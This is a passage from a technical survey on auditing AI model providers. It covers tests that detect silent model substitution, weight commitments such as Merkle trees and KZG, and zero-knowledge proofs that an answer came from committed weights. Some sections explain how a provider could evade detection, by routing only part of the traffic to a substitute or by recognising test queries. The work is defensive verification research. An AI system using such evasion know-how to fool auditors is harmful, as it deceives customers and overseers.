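Even then, the log-probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because other people's requests change the batch, as Thinking Machines explained. Chauvin and colleagues therefore repeat the request and average each token's log-probability. Their statistic S is the mean of |a − b| over all the tokens, where a and b are a token's averages in two periods or from two APIs. They get a p-value by shuffling, as Gao and colleagues do.

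The log-probability method was tested on 58 altered versions of each of five open models to find the smallest change it could detect. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning (further training) on one example, and the removal of about one weight in a thousand. The MMD test became reliable only when half the weights were removed. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the model much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling an API every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with the log-probability method and $146 with MMD. A set of 100 algebra questions detected changes almost as well overall as the log-probabilities, but would cost $332.

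Because the method is cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could run a much larger survey than the 2024 one. They checked 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

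The survey was far less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that the listed probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The survey would have missed subtle changes, and nobody has confirmed what the 37 it detected were. In one, the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that splits text into tokens.

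Most customers cannot run this test. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned the log-probabilities the test needs. In September 2025, OpenAI also ruled out one-token requests to its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter by requiring at least 16 tokens of output, though it did not add this minimum to its own API.

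### Noise, partial substitution and recognisable queries

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much more pessimistic. It calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends trusted hardware instead. Text classifiers trained to recognise a model by its writing were right only about 50% of the time when distinguishing quantized models from the originals, which is no better than guessing. Statistical tests on text needed many queries and still missed subtle substitutions. The latest version of the paper is also more negative about log-probabilities than the first, concluding that inference nondeterminism prevents them from working in real services.

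This result may be compatible with that of Chauvin and colleagues, who built a very sensitive test on log-probabilities, though the two seem to contradict each other. Averaging removes random variation at one endpoint, but not a steady difference between two machines or between two programs that do the arithmetic differently. In *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user compares values for one model in two programs, and a reply explains that small differences are expected. A tester who compares an endpoint with a reference copy has to allow for such differences, and so may miss a subtle substitution. If the tester instead compares the endpoint with its own past outputs, a steady difference cancels out until the provider changes its hardware or software. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot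 tell such a change from a new model.

Sending only part of the traffic to a substitute makes detection harder for any test. If the provider sends a share q of its requests to another model, P_alt, then

P_actual = (1 − q) P_spec + q P_alt

and the difference between P_actual and P_spec is q times what it would be under full substitution. MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks by q². When one request in ten goes to the substitute, the signal falls to a hundredth, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers, or 25,000 where 250 would have done. Even a successful test would not tell the insurer's customer whether her own claim was among the one in ten.

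These tests also assume that the provider treats the tester like any other customer. A provider that recognises test queries can answer them with the model it claims to serve and give everyone else the substitute. Chauvin and colleagues accept that a provider could recognise their one-letter prompt and do this, but think that being caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Zhu and colleagues' prompts should be harder to recognise, but they haven't tried their test against a provider that knows how it works.

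### The need for a reference copy

To compare P_actual with P_spec, the tester needs answers from a model known to be the right one. If the weights are open, anyone who can afford the hardware can run the model themselves. They must also get the precision, prompt template and settings right, since a mistake in any of them could look like a substitution by the provider. The engineer who ran Kimi K2 with a faulty template would have seen a large difference from Moonshot's API, even though the fault was in the local copy.

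A tester with a reference copy of the model could learn more from each answer if the provider helped. *DiFR* (2025) proposes that the tester and provider use the same seed, the number that determines the random choices, so that a re-run with the right model should pick almost the same tokens.

Outsiders have no copy of a closed model such as GPT or Claude to run, so they can only compare the API's answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues suggest this as the other use for their test. It can detect a change, but it cannot establish which model the provider was serving at the start. If the insurer loaded the stingy weights 97, 98, 90 on the first day and never changed them, June's answers would match March's and the test would find nothing wrong.

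An auditor with access to the closed model could partly close this gap. The rank-based test needs a working copy of the model to compute its scores, but MMD needs only a stored sample of answers. The auditor could therefore record a few hundred answers during the audit, keep the prompts secret and send them to the public API months later. Each check would reveal its prompts to the provider, so the auditor would need a fresh set every time. The auditor would also have to run the model on its own machine, because the provider's API could be serving a different model when the answers are recorded.

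## Committing to billions of weights with hashes and polynomials

An auditor who has a closed model on its own machine can compute a commitment to the weights as well as store sample answers, but everyone has to agree on exactly which bytes to hash. For example, the toy weights 97, 98 and 99 are 61 62 63 in hexadecimal when stored as one byte each. Stored as 16-bit integers, they become 61 00 62 00 63 00, which has an unrelated SHA-256 hash, even though each customer's score from the model stays the same.

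### Turning a model into bytes

Serialization converts a data structure into a sequence of bytes. It is canonical if the same model always produces the same sequence. A large model stores its weights in hundreds of tensors, which are rectangular arrays of numbers. A canonical format has to fix the order of the tensors, the name, shape and data type of each one, and the order of the bytes within each number. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, keeps a dictionary that maps each layer's name to its tensor. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) point out in *Sentry*, a system for checking models on graphics processors (GPUs), that the tensors themselves are scattered across the GPU's memory. A program that hashed the memory from start to finish could therefore get a different result each time it loaded the same model.

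Leaving out the shape or the storage order is worse, because two different models can then have the same hash. The bytes 1, 2, 3, 4 could represent a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), or one with the rows (1, 3) and (2, 4) if the software stores columns first. A provider that had hashed only the numbers could later claim either matrix, so the commitment would not be binding. The hash must therefore cover the tensors' shapes and storage order as well as their contents.

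*How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes one way to fix all this. Tinfoil, a company that runs open models inside protected hardware, has a program that downloads an exact version of a model from Hugging Face, the main public site for open models. The program checks the files against the site's checksums, puts the folders into a standard layout and packs everything into a read-only disk image. Anyone can repeat these steps and compare hashes.

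### What a signature adds

A digital signature can give Alice, who downloaded Ubuntu, a good reason to trust the published hash. The publisher computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a standard format for signing models. According to OpenSSF, the signer lists every file with its hash, including configuration files and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). The signer then signs the whole list once and stores the signature in a separate file alongside the model. Signers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service. As Gan and Ghodsi explain, Sigstore ties signatures to an online login and records them in a public log. The person checking a model then states whose signature they expect and which login service should have confirmed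 that identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

A signature therefore establishes who vouched for a hash. In the insurance example, the insurer could sign both the fair model and the stingy one, and both signatures would be valid. Gan and Ghodsi design their system to guard against someone who tampers with a model after an honest developer has signed it. But the customer suspects the insurer that signed the model, so she needs the auditor's signature.

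Someone also has to check the signature. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to arrange the check by hand when a server downloads a model. Tinfoil adds that a valid signature does not protect a file from changes made after the check. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) emphasises that a signature on the original weights does not show that a quantized file came from them. Every conversion therefore needs a new signature.

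### A Merkle tree over 140 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB. To check one weight against a single SHA-256 hash of the file, a verifier has to read the entire file, but a Merkle tree avoids this.

Suppose a file has four blocks. The committer hashes each block to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and then hashes the results in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

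The root is the commitment. To open block 3, the committer sends the block, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the block to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with the root. To pass off a different block 3, the committer would have to find two inputs with the same hash somewhere along this path.

Tinfoil uses blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes), which would divide the 70-billion-weight model into about 34 million blocks. Each added level doubles the number of blocks a binary tree can hold. A tree with 25 levels holds 2²⁵ blocks, or about 33.6 million, which is slightly too few, so the model needs 26 levels. An opening contains the block itself and one 32-byte hash per level, for a total of 832 bytes of hashes.

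The tree can also have more than two branches at each node. Tinfoil's has 128, because 128 hashes of 32 bytes fill exactly one 4 KB block. The figures for the 140 GB model are:

| | 2 branches per node | 128 branches per node |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 26 | 4 |
| Hashes in one opening | 26 | 508 |
| Size of one opening | 832 bytes | 16,256 bytes |
| Extra storage for the tree | about 1.6% | about 0.8% |

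The wide tree takes less space and has fewer levels, but an opening must include the other 127 hashes at every level. This is a drawback when the committer sends openings to a distant verifier, but it matters little when the tree sits on the same disk as the weights, as in Tinfoil's system, where the server checks each block while loading it.

Building the tree takes a modest amount of time and only has to be done once. Tinfoil took 5 seconds to package a 549 MB model and 13 minutes 25 seconds to package the 554 GB Kimi K2, and much of that time was spent writing the disk image. The blocks are independent, so a GPU can hash thousands at once. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their GPU version was up to 269 times faster with the SHA-3 hash function. It was between 1.1 and 30 times faster with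 SHA-256, for which ordinary processors have special instructions.

Gan and Ghodsi use 8 KB blocks by default, so their root for a model would differ from one computed over 4 KB blocks. A verifier can use a published root only if it comes with the block size, the number of branches and the hash function. Their system can also produce a separate hash for every layer, which would let a developer show that fine-tuning had changed only some layers.

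### Why hashes are awkward inside proofs

Opening a block reveals the weights in it but does not show that the provider used them. A zero-knowledge proof can show that secret weights produced an answer, but it uses arithmetic in a finite field, usually the whole numbers below some prime p, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by p. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9. A model's additions and multiplications translate fairly directly into this arithmetic once its weights are rounded to integers.

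SHA-256 is inefficient to express in field arithmetic because it shuffles and combines individual bits. One of its basic steps, exclusive or (XOR), returns 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. In a field, this becomes a + b − 2ab. A computer can XOR 32 pairs of bits in a single instruction, but a proof has to split each number into its bits and then use 32 multiplications. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so hashing 140 GB means running its inner function about 2.2 billion times, and with standard techniques each run takes tens of thousands of multiplications. Proving the hash would take hundreds of times more arithmetic than the roughly 70 billion multiplications the model needs to produce a token. Cryptographers have designed hash functions from field arithmetic, such as Poseidon, which reduce this work considerably, but the proof still has to include hashing every weight.

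Polynomial commitments avoid this because they use the same arithmetic as the proof. The proof can therefore end with a claim about one value of a polynomial, which can be checked using the commitment.

### Writing the weights as a polynomial

The usual construction is the multilinear extension. Number the positions in a weight tensor W in binary, so that each position b is a string of bits b₁, …, bₙ. The polynomial has one variable for each bit:

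f(r) = Σ_b W[b] · eq(b, r)

eq(b, r) = Π_j [b_j r_j + (1 − b_j)(1 − r_j)]

The product runs over the n bits and the sum over all 2ⁿ positions. If r is a string of bits, eq(b, r) equals 1 when b and r are the same and 0 otherwise, so f(r) is the weight at position r. But r can also be any other point in the field, in which case f(r) combines all the weights.

The insurer's three weights fit into a 2 by 2 matrix if a zero fills the empty place:

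| | b₂ = 0 | b₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ = 0 | 97 | 98 |
| b₁ = 1 | 99 | 0 |

The polynomial is

f(r₁, r₂) = 97(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + 98(1 − r₁)r₂ + 99r₁(1 − r₂) + 0·r₁r₂

At (0, 1) only the second term survives and f = 98, the weight in that position. At (2, 3),

f(2, 3) = 97(−1)(−2) + 98(−1)(3) + 99(2)(−2) = 194 − 294 − 396 = −496

which is 9 in the field with p = 101. If the insurer lowers the 99 to 90, the value changes to −460, or 45 in the field.

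Changing one weight changes f almost everywhere. The fair and the stingy polynomials differ by 9r₁(1 − r₂), which is zero only where r₁ = 0 or r₂ = 1. That is 201 of the 10,201 points in the small field, or just under 2%. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, any two different multilinear polynomials in n variables agree at a random point with probability at most n/p. Real schemes often use a prime of about 255 bits, so for any model this chance is effectively zero.

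### KZG commitments

A single value f(r) is not a commitment if the committer knows r in advance, because the committer can change one weight and adjust a second to keep f(r) the same, as the insurer did with the checksum that multiplied the weights by 1, 2 and 3. The KZG scheme, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published in 2010, prevents this by keeping the multipliers secret.

It relies on a group, a set of objects that can be multiplied together, in which computing gˣ from x is easy but recovering x from gˣ is infeasible. Someone picks a secret point τ = (τ₁, …, τₙ), publishes g raised to the power eq(b, τ) for every position b, and destroys τ. The committer raises each published element to the power of the corresponding weight and multiplies the results:

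C = Π_b (g^eq(b, τ))^W[b] = g^f(τ)

*Binary Linear Tree Commitment-based Ownership Protection for Distributed Machine Learning* (Xie and Yu, 2024) uses this formula to let people who train a model together prove their contributions. The committer evaluates the polynomial at a point it does not know, which produces one group element however many weights there are. That element takes 48 bytes on the commonly used curve BLS12-381.

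To open the commitment at a point r, the committer claims a value y and proves that f(r) = y. The proof uses the fact that f(X) − y can be divided up exactly when f really equals y at r:

f(X) − y = Σ_i q_i(X)(X_i − r_i)

If X = r, every bracket on the right is zero, so the left side must be zero too. For the toy model at (2, 3),

f(X₁, X₂) + 496 = (2 − 100X₂)(X₁ − 2) − 199(X₂ − 3)

The committer computes q₁ = 2 − 100X₂ and q₂ = −199 by polynomial division and sends g^q₁(τ) and g^q₂(τ). The verifier then uses a pairing to check the equation at the secret point τ. A pairing is a function e for which e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = e(g, g)ᵃᵇ, so the verifier can multiply two hidden exponents without learning either.

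The setup is the weak point, because anyone who kept τ would know the multipliers and could find other weights with the same commitment, as the insurer did with the checksum. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), whose *TensorCommitments* builds on KZG, acknowledge that a compromised setup destroys binding and suggest spreading the setup over several participants. In the usual arrangement, τ stays secret as long as at least one participant deletes their share.

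### Schemes without a secret setup

Two other families of schemes take advantage of the way f(r) splits into rows and columns. At (2, 3), the row factors of the toy matrix are 1 − 2 = −1 and 2. Combining the rows gives

−1 × (97, 98) + 2 × (99, 0) = (101, −98)

and applying the column factors 1 − 3 = −2 and 3 gives 101(−2) + (−98)(3) = −496, the same value as before.

In a Hyrax-type scheme, the committer makes a separate commitment to each row, using group elements that anyone can generate from public randomness. The verifier can use the row factors to combine these into a commitment to the combined row. The committer then reveals the combined row or, to keep the weights secret, proves that row's contribution to f(r) in zero knowledge.

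Hash-based schemes need no such group. In Ligero, the committer uses an error-correcting code to encode each row as a longer one, so that any two different rows differ in many places, and commits to the columns with a Merkle tree. The verifier encodes the combined row the same way and checks the result against a few hundred randomly chosen columns. FRI instead repeatedly folds a polynomial to half its size, committing to each result with a Merkle root, until the polynomial is small enough to send in full.

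The table compares the schemes for an 8192 by 8192 matrix, a size found in models with about 70 billion weights. It assumes 32-byte elements for Hyrax and 48-byte elements for KZG.

| | KZG | Hyrax type | Ligero or FRI type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | secret point that someone must destroy | public random elements | choice of hash function |
| Commitment | 48 bytes | 8,192 elements, about 260 KB | 32 bytes |
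| Size of an opening | 26 elements, 1,248 bytes | about 260 KB, less with an extra proof | tens or hundreds of KB for FRI, megabytes for Ligero |
| Committer's main work in opening | tens of millions of group operations | tens of millions of field multiplications | field arithmetic and hashing |
| Hiding | needs an added random term | built in | needs salts and random masks |
| Large quantum computer | breaks binding | breaks binding | no known practical attack |

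A large quantum computer could recover x from gˣ. With KZG, it could extract τ from the published parameters, and a provider could then open an old commitment to any weights it chose. The risk is greater for a commitment meant to serve as evidence decades from now than for one used next month to show that the provider is still running the audited model.

KZG has the smallest openings, but its public parameters are large. The setup must publish a 48-byte element for each of the matrix's 2²⁶ (about 67 million) entries, which comes to 3.2 GB. One polynomial for all 70 billion weights would need at least 3.4 TB of parameters, or 6.6 TB after rounding the number of positions up to a power of two.

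Designers therefore commit to each tensor separately and reuse the same parameters, which only need to be large enough for the biggest tensor. Seventy billion weights would fill about 1,043 matrices of this size, so a list of the commitments would take around 50 KB. The provider can hash the list into one short string, but the hash must also cover each tensor's name and position. Otherwise the provider could swap two layers of the same shape undetected.

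### Measurements from TensorCommitments

TensorCommitments applies KZG to language models, but it commits to the model's activations, the internal values the model computes while answering a particular request. The provider arranges these values in a grid with several dimensions and fits a polynomial with one variable per dimension. Fitting is much faster this way than when the values are treated as a single long list. In a test with 4,096 values, Baser and colleagues fitted a one-variable polynomial in 4.1 seconds and a two-variable polynomial in 0.125 seconds.

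The provider puts the commitments into a "Terkle tree", which is like a Merkle tree except that each node is a polynomial commitment to its children instead of a hash. The provider returns the root with its answer, and the verifier then chooses some layers to inspect. The provider opens selected values from those layers, and the verifier recomputes them from each layer's inputs and weights, allowing for small numerical differences.

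Baser and colleagues timed this with LLaMA2-13B, which has 13 billion weights, on a 512-token answer that took 10.165 seconds to produce. The provider needed another 98.6 milliseconds, just under 1% more, and the verifier needed about 12 milliseconds. The root and the accompanying proofs took up 880 bytes, not counting the data for the recomputation, and the setup parameters took up 80.6 MB. The system detected 96% of the attacks in their main test, and 90% when the provider secretly ran some layers in 4-bit arithmetic.

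Those rates depend on which layers the provider alters. The verifier prefers to check layers that strongly affect the output. If it always checks the same ones, a provider that knows this can alter the others without being caught, although only about 4% of such alterations changed the output in the tests. When the verifier chose layers at random, about 20% of attacks went undetected, and roughly half of those changed the output.

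Baser and colleagues report that, for nearly 17 million items and 64 branches per node, verification took about 17 seconds with a Merkle tree and 12 milliseconds with their own method. This comparison is difficult to accept as it stands, because a Merkle opening in such a tree contains only 252 hashes, which an ordinary processor can check in well under a millisecond. The 17 seconds presumably include other work or many openings.

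The insurer's customer could not use this system, because the verifier needs the weights to recompute anything. An auditor with its own copy of the weights could use it without a GPU. The activation commitment alone does not identify the audited model, so the auditor would first have to check its copy against the weight commitment.

### Keeping secret weights secret

A Merkle tree needs more care with random strings than a single hash does, because each opening includes the hash of a neighbouring block. Suppose a developer fine-tunes only the last few layers of a public model and wants to hide which model it started from. If the neighbouring block is unchanged, a competitor can hash the same block of every well-known open model and find the match.

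Mixing one random string, or salt, into all the blocks doesn't help for long, because the first opening reveals it. Each block needs its own:

leaf_i = H(salt_i ‖ i ‖ block_i)

The committer can derive all 34 million salts from one secret key instead of storing a gigabyte of random strings. An opening then reveals one block and its salt, and the other blocks stay hidden. For public weights, salts would be a drawback because outsiders would need them as well as the published files to rebuild the tree.

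Plain polynomial commitments are open to the same guessing. Xie and Yu list hiding among the properties of their scheme, but their formula for C contains no fresh randomness. The commitments in TensorCommitments are also deterministic. The standard fix is to multiply C by hˢ, where h is another public group element and s is a random secret number, so that the result could belong to any set of weights.

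Even so, each value f(r) that the committer reveals gives away one equation about the weights, and enough equations would determine them all. A provider that wants to keep its model secret therefore has to hide these values too, and prove in zero knowledge that they are correct.

### Showing that two commitments hold the same weights

An auditor may have signed a Merkle root of the weight file in March, while the provider's proofs in June refer to a polynomial commitment. Unless something links the two, the provider could have computed the polynomial commitment from different weights.

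The easiest solution is for the auditor to compute both commitments while it has the weights, and sign the two commitments as a pair. It has to use a fixed rule for converting the file's floating-point numbers to integers, because otherwise the two commitments may correspond to slightly different models. If the auditor no longer has access to the weights, the provider can give a zero-knowledge proof that the numbers inside the polynomial commitment hash to the signed root. Proving a hash takes a lot of computation, but the provider has to do it only once per model instead of once per answer.

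Linking two polynomial commitments, such as a KZG one and a Hyrax one, takes much less computation. Once the provider has committed to both polynomials, the verifier picks a random point and the provider proves that they have the same value there. If one held the toy weights and the other the stingy weights, their values at (2, 3) would be 9 and 45. The verifier must not reveal the point before both commitments are fixed, since the provider could then prepare two different polynomials that agree there. Both schemes must also use the same field. Otherwise the values are not comparable, and the provider needs a more elaborate proof that the entries are the same integers in each.

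In a spot check, a weaker option, the provider opens randomly chosen blocks of the Merkle tree and the matching positions of the polynomial. If 1% of the blocks differ, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But Liu and Tsai note that the number of checks needed grows in proportion to N/m when m of N units are altered. For a 50% chance of finding a single altered block among 34 million, the verifier would have to check half the file, which would also reveal half the model.

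### Updating a commitment

When one block changes, the owner of a binary Merkle tree over the 140 GB file has to recompute 27 hashes, one for the block and one for each level above it. Gan and Ghodsi also implement a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of all the blocks. To update it, the owner subtracts the old block's hash and adds the new one. The owner has to hash each block together with its position, because otherwise someone could rearrange the blocks without changing the total.

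A KZG commitment is about as easy to update. If the weight at position b changes by ξ, the new commitment is

C′ = C · (g^eq(b, τ))^ξ

For the insurer's change from 99 to 90, ξ is −9. Xie and Yu arrange the opening proofs in a tree as well, so the owner can update them after such a change without recomputing everything. Baser and colleagues show that the same property holds for whole tensors. The product of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of their tensors. A provider can therefore publish a commitment to the difference between two versions, and anyone can multiply it by the old commitment to check the new one.

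Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight in the layers it touches, so the provider can reuse little of its commitment to those layers. LoRA updates are easier to commit to because they represent the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. At a typical rank of 16, the change to an 8192 by 8192 matrix takes about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million. The provider can keep the commitment to the original matrix and commit to the thin ones separately. But the auditor examined the model without them, so it would have to test the combination before its approval could cover the new version.

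## Zero-knowledge proofs that an answer came from committed weights

Once the auditor has approved a commitment, the insurer can prove to a customer that the committed weights decided her claim, without showing her the weights. Call the commitment com, the facts of her claim x and the decision y. The insurer proves that

there exist W and r such that com = Commit(W; r) and y = f(W, x)

W is the list of weights, r is the random string in the commitment, and f is the architecture. The customer knows com, x, y and f, while W and r stay secret.

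Proving only that a suitable W and r exist would be too weak, because other weights with the same hash must exist even though nobody can find them. The systems below therefore prove that the insurer knows a suitable W and r, a property called knowledge soundness.

### One statement instead of two

Our customer has receipts and a paid-up policy but no police report, so x = (0, 1, 1). With the audited weights 97, 98, 99 she scores 197, and the insurer has to pay. If the insurer only had to prove that y = f(W, x), with y = "deny", it could use the weights 97, 98, 90, which give her 188, or three zeros, which result in a denial for everybody. The proof would be valid, because some weights do produce a denial for her claim. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a proof is not much use by itself, because the verifier can't tell which model the provider used.

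Adding a separate proof that the insurer can open com would not help. The insurer could open com with 97, 98, 99 and compute the decision with 97, 98, 90, and both proofs would be valid. A single statement has to use the same W for both the opening and the decision. Then the insurer cannot prove the denial, because it can open com only with 97, 98, 99, and those weights give her 197 points.

The customer must also check x and f. If the insurer leaves out her receipts and uses x = (0, 0, 1), the score is 99, and the insurer can produce a valid proof of denial for a claim she didn't submit. If the insurer raises the threshold inside f from 190 to 200, her claim is also denied, even with the genuine weights. In practice, a small file called the verification key fixes f, so she needs the same key that the auditor used.

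A language model's answer also depends on the random numbers used to select each token. A provider that could choose these numbers afterwards could make the audited model produce almost any text, including text that a cheaper model wrote. The statement being proved therefore has to include a seed that the provider could not choose to suit the answer.

### From the audit to the customer's answer

The full cycle has three steps:

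1. The insurer publishes com.
2. The auditor chooses test claims, and the insurer returns the results with a proof that the weights in com produced them.
3. The insurer sends each customer a decision with a proof about the same com.

The insurer has to commit to a model before it sees the test claims, because otherwise it could train one to do well on exactly those claims.

South and colleagues built a system that puts the hash of the weights into every proof. A toolkit called EZKL converts the model into a circuit, a set of equations that hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. The provider then proves each test case separately. It can publish all the proofs together, which total less than 100 MB for a small classifier of handwritten digits. But this reveals every output, and a competitor could train a copy of the model on them. The provider can instead wrap the proofs in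 a further proof that reveals only the final score. That protects the model better, but it would also hide, for example, that a face recognition system works much better on white men than on other people.

These are some of their measurements for a single proof:

| Model | Weights | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB | 715 KB |
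| Small neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

An insurer that scores claims by simple regression could therefore prove each decision in a tenth of a second. Proofs for the language model take much longer. It has fewer weights than the image generator but performs about four times as many operations, and each proof covers only one token. A test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take 32 days if the proofs ran one after another. South and colleagues also found that memory is the main limit on model size, because the proving key, a file the provider needs to make proofs, is so large.

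The provider can answer immediately and send the proof minutes or hours later, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". They acknowledge that a late proof shows only that the committed model can produce y from x, and that a different model may have produced the original answer. This makes little difference to the insurer's customer, since she still learns that the audited model would have reached the same decision.

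*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that extends these proofs to training. The developer publishes commitments to the training data and the final weights, along with proofs that training on that data produced those weights. A user can then ask the developer to compute a function of the data and weights, such as a check for copyrighted pictures. The developer returns the result with a proof, which includes hashing the weights again to show that they are the committed ones.

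Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on a small film recommender and on versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights at full size. They estimated the cost of several audits at cloud computing prices:

- $10.59 to check whether the recommender ranked a particular film unusually low, using about 15,000 samples
- $108 to compare the 1,020 flower photos in a training set with a copyright holder's picture
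- $8,456 to train the recommender twice and measure how a change in its inputs or settings affected its recommendations

ZKAudit allows a developer to start from a public model that someone else has trained, in which case the proof for the copyright audit covers only the photos used after that point. It also does not stop a developer from committing to deliberately manipulated data.

### The cost of checking the commitment

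ZKAudit and the method of South and colleagues both recompute, inside the proof, a hash of all the model's weights. Lycklama and colleagues measured existing ways of checking commitments and found that, for some larger models, the check took more than 90% of the proving time, with the rest spent on the model's calculation.

The Artemis system uses a polynomial commitment. Its proof shows that a polynomial formed from the weights used in the calculation has the same value at a random point as the committed polynomial. This takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, far less computation than hashing the weights. For VGG, an image classifier, Artemis reduced the total work from 11.5 times that of a proof with no commitment check to 1.1 times. The check's share of the work fell from about 91% to 9%.

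Lycklama and colleagues also describe a shortcut in EZKL that makes the link with almost no overhead by leaving out the random values that hide the weights. The resulting proof is no longer zero-knowledge. A provider with secret weights has to watch for this because, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, people in the cryptocurrency industry often apply "ZK" to proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge.

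The amount of computation the check requires depends on the number of weights, not on the length of the answer. A provider that covers a 500-token answer with a single proof can run the check once, whereas separate proofs for each token would repeat it 500 times.

### Proving times for language models

Proofs for language models have become much faster since South and colleagues' tests. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a run of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. An older system took 4,026 seconds on the same task. zkGPT uses a Hyrax-type commitment, which the provider can open directly at the end of the proof. The published breakdown of the 21.8 seconds does not list that opening separately, so it is hard to tell how much time the link to the committed weights adds.

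zkGPT covers one token at a time. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, prove a whole answer. They take advantage of the fact that the provider has already generated the text by the time it starts the proof. It can therefore prove that the finished sequence is correct without reproducing the token-by-token generation inside the circuit, which would be much more expensive. DeepProve handles about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer family of open models from Google. Checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. With the work divided among several machines, the rate rises to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

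Some reported figures for larger models are harder to assess. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an August 2026 article from the IT company noze, examines the claims of Attestable, a start-up that had just announced that it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs. Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 GPU. That is about 37 times DeepProve's single-machine speed on Gemma 3, for a model larger than any in the Gemma 3 family. But Attestable labels its results "alpha" and had not named its proof system or stated the total proving time, and noze found nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test. The same article cites a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core but does not describe the experiment.

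| Source | Model | Proving time per token | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | 21.8 s | 101 KB |
| Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 | 0.34 s | — |
| Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 0.70 s | — |
| Preprint cited by noze | Llama-3 8B | 150 s | — |
| Attestable, as reported by noze | Gemma 4 31B | 0.02 s (unconfirmed) | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB |

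The hardware and the length of text differ from row to row, so the table shows progress only roughly. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, DeepProve, judging by its speed on GPT-2, would need more than three minutes per token for a model with 70 billion weights, and about 27 hours for a 500-token answer. Unless Attestable's figures hold up, providers of large models cannot prove every answer. Qu and colleagues suggest that regulators query a service anonymously and demand proofs for those answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but produces larger proofs.

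### Fixed-point proofs and floating-point servers

Most of these systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one a normal server performs. The server uses floating-point numbers, but the proof requires whole numbers, so the provider multiplies each value by a scale factor and rounds the result. This method is called fixed-point arithmetic.

Suppose the insurer's weights for receipts and a paid-up policy were 94.6 and 94.7. Our customer would score 189.3, below the threshold of 190, and the server would deny her claim. The model in the proof, with both weights rounded to 95, would score her at 190 and approve the claim. An honest insurer could not then prove its own decision. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by a scale factor of 10 solves this, because 946 + 947 = 1,893, which is below 1,900.

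A proof takes longer to generate when its arithmetic is more precise. In ZKAudit, raising the scale factor from 2¹² to 2¹⁵ increased the time to prove one training step on one image from 47.5 to 328.3 seconds. At the higher setting, the trained image classifiers were at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary floating-point versions. The rounding method also affects accuracy. In a separate test, a MobileNet classifier scored 70.4% when the proof's arithmetic rounded to the nearest number and 59.1% when it always rounded down.

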